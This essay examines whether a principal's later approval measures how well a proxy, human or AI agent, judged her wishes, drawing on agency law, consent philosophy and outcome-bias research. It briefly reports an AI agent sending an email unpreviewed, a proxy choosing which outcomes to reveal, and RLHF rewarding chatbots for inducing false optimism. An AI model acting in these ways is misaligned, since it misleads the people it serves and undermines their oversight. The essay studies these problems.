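# Approval after the fact as a measure of a proxy's accuracy

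## What is being scored, and why approval looks like the answer

People sometimes have to leave their decisions to someone else. A company director on a three-month sabbatical, for example, might hand the inbox and household bills to an assistant or an AI agent. The principal is the person whose decisions are being made, and the proxy is the person or AI system making them. While away, the principal cannot answer questions or has asked not to be sent any, so the proxy has to work from instructions and what it knows of the principal's habits.

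When the principal comes back, she learns what the proxy did and says whether she approves. Her approval is what lawyers call ratification, because she gives it after the decision and with knowledge of it. She may accept a decision that she would not have made herself. Many people still treat her approval as a score, naturally inferring that if she approves of nearly everything, the proxy must have judged her wishes well.

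### Departure, decision and return

For example, the principal tells her assistant before leaving in June that she wants no travel in the autumn. In the fifth week, someone invites her to speak in Lisbon in October. The principal knows that her sister has just moved there, but the assistant doesn't. If anyone could have asked the principal that week, she would have said yes. When she returns in September, she is worn out and would rather stay at home.

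So she wanted to decline the invitation when she left, to accept it when the decision was made, and to decline it again when she returned. An assistant who accepted it matched her wishes at the time of the decision, but not her wishes at departure or on return. Whether the assistant was accurate depends on which of these wishes the score uses as its target, and people disagree about which target is right.

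At the time of the decision, in week five, the principal knew nothing of the invitation and so had no opinion about it. She had only a disposition to say yes if asked and given the facts then available. When people say that a proxy judged someone's wishes correctly, they usually mean that the proxy's judgment matched a hypothetical choice like this, which nobody can observe directly.

Her verdict on return is different again. Suppose she finds the flights booked and the organisers delighted. She may sincerely say that this is fine and that she will go, while thinking that she would have declined if the choice were still open. Her approval is a response to something already done, which she must now accept or undo, so it does not quite measure even her present wishes.

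### The match rate and the approval rate

Over the three months, the assistant makes 200 decisions about invitations, bills, repairs, and which callers to put off until September. The principal returns, reviews the list, and approves 180.

What share of the proxy's 200 decisions would the target have made the same way? Her approval rate, the share she approves afterward, is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent. The match rate is the share on which the proxy chose what she says she wanted.

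The 180 approvals do not show how accurate the proxy was. Once we choose a target, we can sort the decisions by whether they matched it and by whether she approved them. Below are four hypothetical breakdowns, each with 180 approvals.

| | Matched, approved | Matched, rejected | Mismatched, approved | Mismatched, rejected | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 180 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 90% |
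| Case B | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| Case C | 162 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Case D | 176 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 95% |

Case A is what people hope for when they count approvals. In case B the assistant went against her wishes half the time, and she approved most of those decisions anyway. Her false approval rate, the share of mismatched decisions she approves, is 80%. In case D she rejected 14 decisions she would have made herself, perhaps because they turned out badly, so the approval rate is too low.

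In case C, she approves 90 percent of the matched decisions and 90 percent of the mismatched ones, so her verdict on any particular decision carries no information about whether it matched. Yet the overall approval and match rates agree, so anyone comparing only those totals would call approval an excellent measure.

Inferring a match rate from her 180 approvals would require estimates of how often she approves a mismatch and how often she rejects a match, and the approval count alone provides neither.

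The two rates can differ even when the principal is careful and candid, because often several options are acceptable and she would have picked only one of them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine asking an AI agent to book two weeks in Bora Bora with "some beach time but also some cool experiences", and finding within the hour a fully paid trip that you love. You would sincerely approve it, but you might not have chosen it from all the trips that fit the request. For a holiday, that may not matter much. It matters if someone cites your delight as evidence that the agent can predict your choices, and then gives it decisions with fewer acceptable options.

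Researchers can collect both approval and match rates from the same people. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) includes an interview script for people who have helped build an AI agent to represent their preferences, mainly about energy use. The interviewer asks how well they think the agent represents them. Their answers are a form of approval, though more general than a verdict on each of 200 separate decisions. The agent also answers a set of survey questions, and the researcher compares its answers with the person's own in a follow-up survey, which gives a match rate. The paper's full title raises the possibility that taking part in the design leads people to trust the agent too much, in which case their opinion of it would be higher than its match rate justifies.

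### Ratification in the law of agency

The term ratification comes from the law of agency, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. Lawyers call the proxy an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is a standard American statement of the rules.

In law, ratification applies when an agent acted without authority. If the principal later affirms the act, courts treat it as though the agent had actual authority all along, a definition the Ninth Circuit took from the Restatement in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018). The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, contain much the same rule, as the text in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* shows. In everyday use, and in scoring, "ratification" can mean approval of any decision after the fact. Most of the assistant's 200 decisions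 were presumably within the job, and those bound the principal whether or not she approved, because an agent's authorized acts bind the principal without ratification.

For approval to count legally as ratification, the principal normally has to know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a conscious and affirmative decision to approve, made with full knowledge of all relevant events. In *Kristensen*, a marketing company, Click Media, had contracted with a firm that sent unlawful text messages advertising loans. The plaintiff argued that Click Media had ratified the messages by accepting the benefits without looking into the firm's methods. The court disagreed because there was no evidence that Click Media knew the messages were unlawful, and nothing it did know would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

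An exception applies to principals who know they are missing information and ratify anyway. In an illustration that the Ninth Circuit borrows from the Restatement, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and ratifies the agent's purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, the principal bears the cost. This seems a sensible rule for deciding who pays, but the ratification would be useless as a measurement because the principal had no view about the wiring.

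Consent must also be to something definite. *Ratification*, by the law professor DeMott, discusses a client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and vanished. The client recovered the same sum from a state fund that protects lawyers' clients. The other side's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court declined to find a clear ratification, because nothing in the client's paperwork said that taking the reimbursement would have that effect. By these standards, a principal who skims a list of 200 items and says that it all looks good has ratified less than her assistant might think.

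Courts are strict about what the principal knew, but to find ratification they need not ask what the principal wanted when the agent acted. In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972), a Supreme Court of California case, Joyce Rakestraw considered pledging her own property for a loan to finance a supermarket, then withdrew her consent. Her husband forged her signature on a $75,000 note and a deed of trust over the property. She found out within days of endorsing the lender's cheque. An attorney advised her to report the forgery, but she did not. She claimed the supermarket as hers and demanded stock in the company, and she testified that she went to the market every day. She sought a remedy only three years later, after the business and the marriage had failed and the companies behind the loan had sued. The court held that she had ratified the forgeries, so it threw out the $30,000 judgment she had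 won against Rodrigues, her husband's associate, for his part in the matter.

That one decision plainly conflicts with the last wishes she had expressed before her husband acted, but it counts in his favour when scored by her later approval. The court had no difficulty with this, and it was right on its own reading of the facts, which was that she had endorsed the fraud in the hope of profit and changed her position when the profit failed to appear.

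DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, which the principal can exercise knowing how the market has moved since the agent acted. The principal may ask whether the deal is a good one today. She may also ratify a deal she dislikes because refusing would leave her worse off, although under American law that kind of ratification does not release the agent from liability to her. In some legal systems, a person can even approve, with full effect, a decision she lacked the legal capacity to make when the agent made it. The United States, France, Belgium and the Netherlands require an individual to have capacity only when ratifying, whereas English and Scots law also require it at the time of the agent's act.

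Ratification allocates responsibility. Someone has to be bound by the contract or bear the loss, and the other party needs to know whether it has a deal. The principal's informed consent today is a reasonable basis for settling both, but ratification was not designed to find out what the principal wanted in week five.

Lawyers have other rules for judging the moment when the agent acts. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wishes the act. That authority ends once the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. This still doesn't test whether the act matched the principal's wishes, because a reasonable belief can be wrong. The German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation*, which covers people who manage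 someone else's affairs without instructions, comes closer. A helper can claim expenses if stepping in suited the principal's interest and her "real or presumed will" or, failing that, if the principal ratifies it. Ratification is therefore a separate ground for the same claim, which would be pointless if approval simply proved that the first ground had been met.

Users of AI agents seem to draw a distinction similar to the legal one. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care about whether an action matches what they wanted as well as whether the agent had permission for it. They also want to be able to undo the action and work out afterwards what happened.

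### The appeal of approval as a score

Although approval and matching are different, people use approval to measure matching mostly because it is easy to collect. The principal was going to read through the list anyway, and giving her verdicts takes an afternoon. Consulting her before each decision would defeat the purpose of going away, and even people at their desks tire of being asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents working on users' files, and the users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. Some users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Others got prompts but could not tell what they were agreeing to. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script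 contains. These approvals came before the act, so they are not ratifications, but they suggest that asking in advance does not guarantee an informed answer. A principal who reviews a decision afterwards can at least look at what it did.

Approval also comes from the person concerned. An outside judge would have to guess at the principal's wishes, as the proxy did, and might well be worse at it. It is also hard to tell a principal who is content with a decision that it was not what she wanted. But her authority is greatest on whether she accepts the decision now. She has to reconstruct what she would have said in August, as anyone else would, although she has better evidence to work from.

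The main advantage of approval is that it is available even for decisions nobody foresaw. Instructions written in June will not cover a boiler that bursts in August, or an offer from a buyer neither the principal nor the proxy had heard of. A returning principal can judge all 200 decisions, including the unforeseen ones. But those are also the decisions for which she left the least other evidence of what she wanted, so when approval is the only score available, there is usually very little to check it against.

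## Choosing which wishes the proxy should be scored against

In the case of the Lisbon invitation, the proxy could be scored against the principal's wishes at departure, at the time of the decision or on her return. A fourth option is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, including facts that nobody had at the time. Each of the four suits some kinds of decision and gives the wrong result for others.

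### Four candidate targets

The principal held her departure wishes before the absence began, so nothing the proxy did during it can have shaped them. They are also the only wishes she could have told the proxy about. Sometimes she wants them to prevail over whatever she says later. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* uses the example of Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when the Sirens' song makes him beg for release. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) retells a harder case from Derek Parfit. A young Russian count, a socialist, signs a document giving the estates he will inherit to the peasants. Only his wife can void it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, he has become thoroughly bourgeois and asks her to void it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, although people can normally release others from promises made to them.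 If he is right, a wife who refuses is a good proxy, but she would score zero against her husband's later wishes.

Departure wishes are a poor target when the facts change after the principal has given her instructions. Suppose she tells her assistant in June to leave her savings where they are, and in July the newspapers report that the bank is close to collapse. An assistant who leaves the money there follows her instructions to the letter, but she would never say she wanted this. Departure wishes are a suitable target for limits she means to keep whatever happens, such as a spending cap, and for temptations she expects to feel, such as going back to work early.

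Scoring against the choice the principal would have made at the time allows for new facts without blaming the assistant for events that had not yet happened. But the evaluator has to decide whose facts to use. The principal knew that her sister had moved to Lisbon, and the assistant did not. A score based on the principal's facts measures how well the assistant reproduces her choices, while a score based on the assistant's facts measures how well it reasons from what it has. An assistant could do badly on the first and well on the second just because nobody told it about the move.

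What a person would say if asked can also be a bad guide to what she wants. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. In Pettigrew's view, Bill's values have not changed, and fear is keeping him from acting on them. Brenda, also an atheist, has a religious conversion shortly before she is fatally injured in a car accident. When she asks for a priest, Pettigrew thinks she is acting on values she really holds. A proxy who predicted only their words would treat the two alike. Similarly, if share prices fell sharply, a principal reached by phone might panic and sell, and an assistant who held on would count as having misjudged her. Still, she would have decided most invitations, bills and repairs calmly, so for those her choice at the time is the natural target.

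One argument for scoring the proxy against her wishes on return is that she has to live with the results and may have learned from them. On some matters of taste, she had no wish worth matching until she had tried the thing. But scoring the proxy this way rewards luck. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money without thinking the decision was justified, and anyone who scores the parent by the child's happiness will conclude that the parent has excellent judgment. Wishes on return suit things she can still change and will go on living with, such as the colour of a repainted kitchen or whether to keep a new cleaner.

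People usually want things because of what they believe about them, so there is an argument for asking what the principal would want if fully informed. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Seizing him stops him from doing what he is trying to do, but he presumably doesn't want to fall in the river. Dworkin applies the same idea to laws, asking which restrictions fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own ignorance and weakness. He admits that such an agreement is close to a blank cheque and needs careful limits.

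Scoring a proxy against what the principal would have wanted with full information can penalize reasonable decisions. If she had known that the boiler would not break down over the summer, she would not have paid for boiler cover, so an assistant who sensibly renewed the policy would count as wrong. The scorer also cannot interview the fully informed principal, and if he has to imagine her answers, he may well supply his own. This standard works best on technical questions where her aim is settled and somebody can check the missing facts, such as whether a contract contains a penalty clause.

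### Later approval as the standard itself

Some philosophers go further and argue that later approval can justify what one person does to another. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will eventually see that they were wise, and speaks of "future-oriented consent", meaning consent to what the child will come to welcome.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, proposed a condition based on actual consent as both necessary and sufficient to justify coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's own welfare. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes part of the condition, which requires that the person consented explicitly beforehand, consents explicitly afterwards, or is disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information. Carter's test therefore counts some of a person's better-informed wishes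 as well as her stated ones. Its appeal is that it lets the person affected decide, whereas other theories rely on an observer's opinion of what is good for her. On this view, approval would help to make a proxy's decision acceptable, whatever it showed about the proxy's judgment.

Van De Veer objected that the person might die before consenting, so whether an act was right could depend on a car accident. Chwang replies that luck can spoil prior consent too, since someone might deceive a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed. If reasonable expectation is enough to excuse the surgeon, it should be enough for someone who reasonably expects consent later. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* holds instead that later consent isn't necessary, and that if the man pulled off the bridge is furious, it is wrong to stop him a second time but the first rescue was still justified. The problem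 doesn't arise for scoring, because the principal's death doesn't change how accurate her assistant's 200 decisions were.

A more serious objection is that an intervention can produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. Howard discusses a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that would make a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another and then endorse the treatment. The patient's later approval would justify the treatment, but the treatment itself would have caused that approval. In Howard's other example, which is supposedly true, an elderly clown from the Fratellini family told French television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically.

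Chwang replies that people can manufacture prior consent too. Someone could brainwash a victim on Monday to agree to something on Tuesday, and nobody concludes that agreeing in advance is worthless. The test is whether the consent came about through the person's own reasoning. If brainwashing has changed someone's mind, their earlier opinion should count for more. But children raised in a cult never had an earlier opinion, and neither did children raised in ordinary families, whose parents also instil the values the children later judge them by. Chwang thinks some of these ways of forming an opinion are legitimate and others are not, but leaves open how to tell them apart.

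Howard replies to Rawls that all our values have causes, and that the patient may now have good reasons for them that don't depend on those causes. Even so, Howard does not let predicted approval justify a decision by itself. We also have to ask how the person would have felt about the alternative. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would have been glad of that too, and nobody would suspect him of making the best of a life with fewer options.

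These replies defend later consent fairly well in ethics, but they help much less with measurement. Suppose that in July the assistant books the principal a course of Italian lessons for the autumn. She goes along reluctantly, and by November she loves them. No one bypassed her reasoning, and her approval is legitimate, but the lessons produced the wish they now satisfy, so the assistant cannot have detected it in July. AI systems that alter people's preferences raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

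### Reasonable gladness about a mistaken choice

Brainwashing and broken legs are extreme cases, but Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that even reasonable, well-informed approval is not safe evidence. Harman's first example is an evening spent deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. "If I work, I'll be glad I did" seems a good reason to work. Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels happy.

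A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad she conceived, but she should still wait. Her later preference need not rest on a mistake, since she may accept that her life would have gone better had she waited and still reasonably not wish her child out of existence. Harman makes the same argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the person their child has become. Unlike the teenager's case, that example relies on the view that the parents ought to prefer the implant, which Howard rejects.

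Harman traces the error to a principle called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably believe that you will later prefer it, that the later preference will be reasonable, and that you will be no worse placed then to know or evaluate the facts. The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs are always supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. Reasonable preferences can change without new information, because people become attached to particular people and to the lives they have ended up with.

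A returning principal can be in the same position. Suppose a neighbour emigrates in July, while the principal is away, and offers the household her spaniel. The assistant accepts, although the principal has never wanted a dog and would have refused. She comes home in September and reviews the assistant's decisions a month later, when she has grown attached to the spaniel. She approves, knowing all the facts and remembering that she didn't want a dog. Her approval is reasonable, but the decision was still a mismatch. She would also have approved if the assistant had refused the dog, so her approval doesn't show which choice she would have made.

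Harman thinks gladness is usually a good reason to believe a choice was right, unless something defeats it. Harman lists four defeaters: the gladness is unreasonable, it comes from misleading evidence, it comes from love or attachment, or it comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Howard thinks this is too generous. If the alternative to working on the paper is seeing an old friend, you may be glad whichever you do, and none of the defeaters applies. Most of the assistant's 200 decisions are more like this one than like having a child, so a scorer should follow Howard's advice and ask about the option not chosen, even when love or attachment isn't involved.

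### Weighing past, present and future wishes

Someone who finds all four targets partly right might want to combine them. Pettigrew offers a way to do this, though it is meant for people making their own choices, not for scoring proxies. In a short account published by LSE, Pettigrew compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that members hold in turn. The head may favour their own projects somewhat but has duties to the other members, who stand for one's past and future selves.

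Each self assigns a utility to an option, a number for how much that self values it. The value of the option is the weighted average of these utilities, with weights that add up to one. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. Her past, present and future selves would all give conservation a 6. Her past and present selves give the police a 2, but if she joins she will come to value conformity more, so her future self will give it an 18. With a weight of w on her future self, the police job has a value of 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w, which is higher than conservation's 6 only if w is more than a quarter.

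Pettigrew argues that past selves may deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Selves distant in time may deserve less weight, and so may selves whose values differ greatly from one's present values, which is why the young count need not defer to the landowner he will become.

In the Lisbon case, the method's verdict depends on the weights. Suppose the principal's preference for accepting over declining is −2 in June, +6 in week five and −3 in September. With equal weights the average is +⅓, so the assistant was right to accept. With half the weight on September and a quarter on each of the others, the average is −½, so the assistant was wrong. A scorer who picks the weights after seeing the decisions can therefore get either verdict. The method also needs utilities that can be compared across the principal's different selves, and few principals could supply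 them for 200 household decisions.

Pettigrew also finds a fault in "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning that Harman does not emphasise. Suppose you are choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one and have no present preference. After reading the bleak one, you would rate it 2 and the frothy one 1. After reading the frothy one, you would rate it 9 and the bleak one 5. You would be glad of either choice, but the frothy novel would leave you much better off. A principal's approval shows, at most, that she now prefers what the proxy did to the alternative, not how she would have felt if the proxy had chosen the alternative.

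### Three judgments in one "yes"

When a principal says yes to an item on the list, she may mean that it is what she wanted, that it turned out well, or that the proxy was entitled to do it. Two of Chwang's examples show that these can differ. In one, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You are glad it happened but can still demand that he pay for the bag. In the other, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for him to cite it, but didn't mind and said so. A principal can also get what she wanted and have it turn out badly, as when an assistant buys the shares she would have bought and they promptly fall.

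Even the third judgment, "You were entitled to do it", is ambiguous. It may mean that she had given the proxy the authority, or that she hadn't but will not complain. Chwang's account of consent as not minding covers only the second meaning, and someone deciding how much to delegate next time needs to know which she meant.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, collected separate ratings of success and of wanting to be asked first. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files and send messages. The documents were synthetic and the email account was a test account. After each task the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how successful it was, how far they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The averages on those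 three were:

| Task | Success | Trust | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 mentioned this in their written comments, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. The authors call this "delegation regret", in which users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent went ahead. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only reported what it found and left the students to act on it, and they had little interest in being asked first. After the scheduling task, eight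 students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

The email result is harder to interpret than the name suggests. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order with the same agent, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways at once. The students wanted to review the email before it went out, but their instructions were to draft and send it, and one of them admitted having told the agent to send it, so "unauthorized" is a strong word for what happened.

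Even with these reservations, a single approval score would not have separated approval of the work from permission to do it. A student who approved of the email might have meant only that it was well written. The students were also at the keyboard and could have answered a prompt, whereas a principal who is away has to say before she goes if she wants to keep certain decisions for herself.

### Stating the target before collecting any data

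Whoever will score the proxy can settle most of this in a one-page document, preferably with the principal before she leaves, and in any case before anyone looks at the proxy's decisions.

1. Write down what the score will be used for. If it will help decide whether to give the proxy more decisions of the same kind, score accuracy, normally against what she would have chosen at the time. If the question is whether to keep or undo something, ask what she wants now, and don't report the answer as accuracy.
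2. Sort the expected decisions into kinds and give each kind one target. Fixed limits go with departure wishes, routine business with her choice at the time, matters of taste she can still change with her wishes on return, and technical questions with her informed wishes.
3. Say whose facts count, and up to what date. For informed wishes, say whether to include only facts that someone could have discovered at the time.
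4. List any states of mind in which she does not want her answer to count, such as panic over a falling market.
5. Decide what to do when two targets conflict. Reporting two scores is usually easier than defending a set of weights, but if there are to be weights, fix them now.
6. Give outcome and authority their own questions, so that nobody has to guess which kind of "yes" she meant.

For the principal who went away in June, the entry for invitations might read: "Score your answer against the one I would have given on the day the invitation came, knowing what I knew then. Ask me separately whether I enjoyed the trip and whether you had the authority to accept the invitation."

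## How knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

By the time a principal reviews her proxy's decisions, she knows how most of them turned out, which nobody knew when the proxy made them. Suppose that in July, while the principal is away, a roofer finds loose tiles on her house and estimates a one in twenty chance of a leak before September. Her assistant, acting as her proxy, leaves the repair until she is home, as she would have done herself. In August a storm brings the tiles down and rain ruins the bedroom ceiling.

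She may now wrongly think that the leak was always likely and that anyone could have seen it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Even if she accepts that the chance was one in twenty, she may think worse of the decision because of the ceiling, which is outcome bias.

### Hindsight bias

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that people with hindsight bias don't realise how much learning about an event has changed their view of it, so the event seems to have been more likely than it was. Fischhoff's classic experiments from 1975, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003), compared people who were told an ending to a historical episode with people who were not. Those who were told an ending thought it more probable, whether or not it was a likely one and even when it was false. They also changed their minds about which details were relevant, and were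 largely unaware that the ending had influenced them.

Fischhoff then asked people who knew the outcome to estimate what they would have thought without knowing it, and they overestimated how much they would have known. A returning principal faces the same task when a scorer asks what she would have wanted in July. If she now thinks the leak was obviously coming, she will sincerely say that she would have had the roof mended, and the scorer will record a mismatch even though the assistant did what she would have wanted then. The error can also favour the proxy. If the assistant had paid for the repair against her wishes, the storm might have convinced her that she would have paid for it too.

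The replication record for these experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people, finding an average difference between groups of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 failed to find the effect. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Hindsight bias is probably real, but a scorer can't assume that a particular principal has it, or assume how strong it is.

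### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds in order to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. They gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

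Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had been influenced by them.

Each student had rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and gave it again, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the average ratings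 were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes should not count, and they too rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Baron and Hershey questioned too few students for a firm comparison, but a principal could evidently be biased either because she fails to ignore luck or because she sees no reason to ignore it. In the second case, reminding her to ignore it is unlikely to help.

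People also judge a decision by what would have happened otherwise. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. An assistant who turns down an investment on a principal's behalf may therefore lose the principal's approval just because the price later rises.

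Baron and Hershey's last experiment, on delegation, asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for drawing a red card. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix was unknown. The classmate drew from one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. When the classmate started with the mystery deck and won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate go on deciding and one became less willing. When the classmate started with the mystery deck and lost, three became more willing and 12 less. The rest didn't change. Yet the losing classmate had made the better decision. Both classmates switched decks after the first draw, but a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it, while a black card is a reason to switch.

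Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If the principal doesn't know what the roofer said, the ruined ceiling makes it more likely that the assistant ignored a serious warning. Baron and Hershey accept this, which is why they gave their participants all the information that the decision maker had. A returning principal rarely has all that information, so part of her reaction to a bad outcome may be reasonable. But the outcome is evidence about the assistant's care or competence, not about what she would have wanted in July.

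### Punishing bad luck

The people in those studies judged hypothetical decisions, but in Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), principals and agents played for real money. A principal started each round with $7 and won another $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one winning number, and the agent could use his own $13 to buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She saw how many he had bought and could then punish him by taking up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took.

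When principals saw the roll before deciding, they took about $1.50 on average after a loss and about 50 cents after a win. Part of this gap is fair, since an agent who bought more numbers was more likely to produce a win. But among agents who had bought equally many, a win still reduced the punishment by 67 cents, about as much as a 1.4 standard deviation increase in the agent's purchases. Principals who had to decide before seeing the roll gave more weight to the agent's purchases. Each extra number he bought reduced the punishment by 57 cents, compared with 36 cents when they could see the roll, although that difference was only marginally significant.

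Principals did little to protect themselves from the bias. About 90 percent looked at the roll early when doing so was free, and 30 percent still looked when it cost 25 cents. The agents understood the situation better. When they controlled whether the principal saw the roll before punishing them, they revealed good luck 85 percent of the time and bad luck 46 percent of the time. An assistant who writes the summary a principal reads on returning can also choose which outcomes to reveal, and may well favor the good ones.

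Having outsiders judge the agent didn't help either. Brownback and Kuhn recruited people online who had no stake in the roll, and luck affected their punishments just as much relative to the agent's purchases. They showed other outsiders a single round and asked them to guess how many numbers the agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. The guesses were 0.16 higher when the roll had been lucky. The effect is small, but a principal who gives more authority to a proxy whose decisions happened to turn out well makes the same mistake.

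### How a gambling proxy can outscore an accurate one

If principals reward luck, agents may do better by choosing whatever usually turns out well, even if the principals would not have chosen it. Moritz Loewenfeld has modelled this for principals who decide whether to pay a bonus after seeing both the agent's choice and the result. In the model, these principals can end up rewarding the option they like least when it usually pays more than the alternative.

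The worse of two options can usually pay more, as an example with a die shows. Option B pays the number rolled, from $1 to $6. Option A pays $7 on a one and otherwise a dollar less than the number rolled. Both offer an equal chance of each amount from $1 to $5, but A's top prize is $7 and B's is $6, so A is clearly better. Yet B pays more on five rolls out of six, so a principal who compares the two results after the roll will usually wish the agent had picked B. In Loewenfeld's experiment, agents expected principals to reward the wrong choice in a situation like this, but most agents made the right choice anyway.

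In the case of the returning principal, suppose that 50 of the assistant's 200 decisions offer a safe option and a gamble. For example, the assistant could buy a refundable fare or a cheaper nonrefundable one, or send a parcel insured or uninsured. The principal is cautious and would take the safe option every time. A gambling assistant takes all 50 gambles, and 40 of them pay off. An accurate assistant takes the safe option every time, but 20 of the 50 decisions turn out badly through bad luck, as when a well-reviewed plumber floods the kitchen. Suppose also that the principal approves 90 percent of decisions that turn out well and 30 percent of those that turn out badly.

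| | Gambling assistant | Accurate assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Matched her wishes | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Approved after a good outcome | 36 of 40 | 27 of 30 |
| Approved after a bad outcome | 3 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| Approval rate | 78% | 66% |

The gambling assistant gets the higher approval rate although he never matched her wishes. He may also have lost her money. If each successful gamble saves $30 compared with the safe option and each failure costs $400, his 40 successes save $1,200 and his 10 failures cost $4,000, leaving her $2,800 worse off. An approval rate counts every success equally, so it favours a proxy who takes many small gains at the risk of a few large losses.

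### The case for waiting until the consequences are known

In the cases so far, knowing the outcome has only made the principal's verdict worse, but Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that it can make feedback much better. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI chatbots. People rate or compare a chatbot's replies, and training makes the replies they prefer more common. Raters usually give this feedback straight after a conversation, before they have acted on the advice and found out whether it was good.

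A person giving a chatbot immediate feedback has to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Training on that feedback therefore rewards the chatbot for making people optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified. Feedback given later depends less on prediction, so it rewards the chatbot less for creating false optimism.

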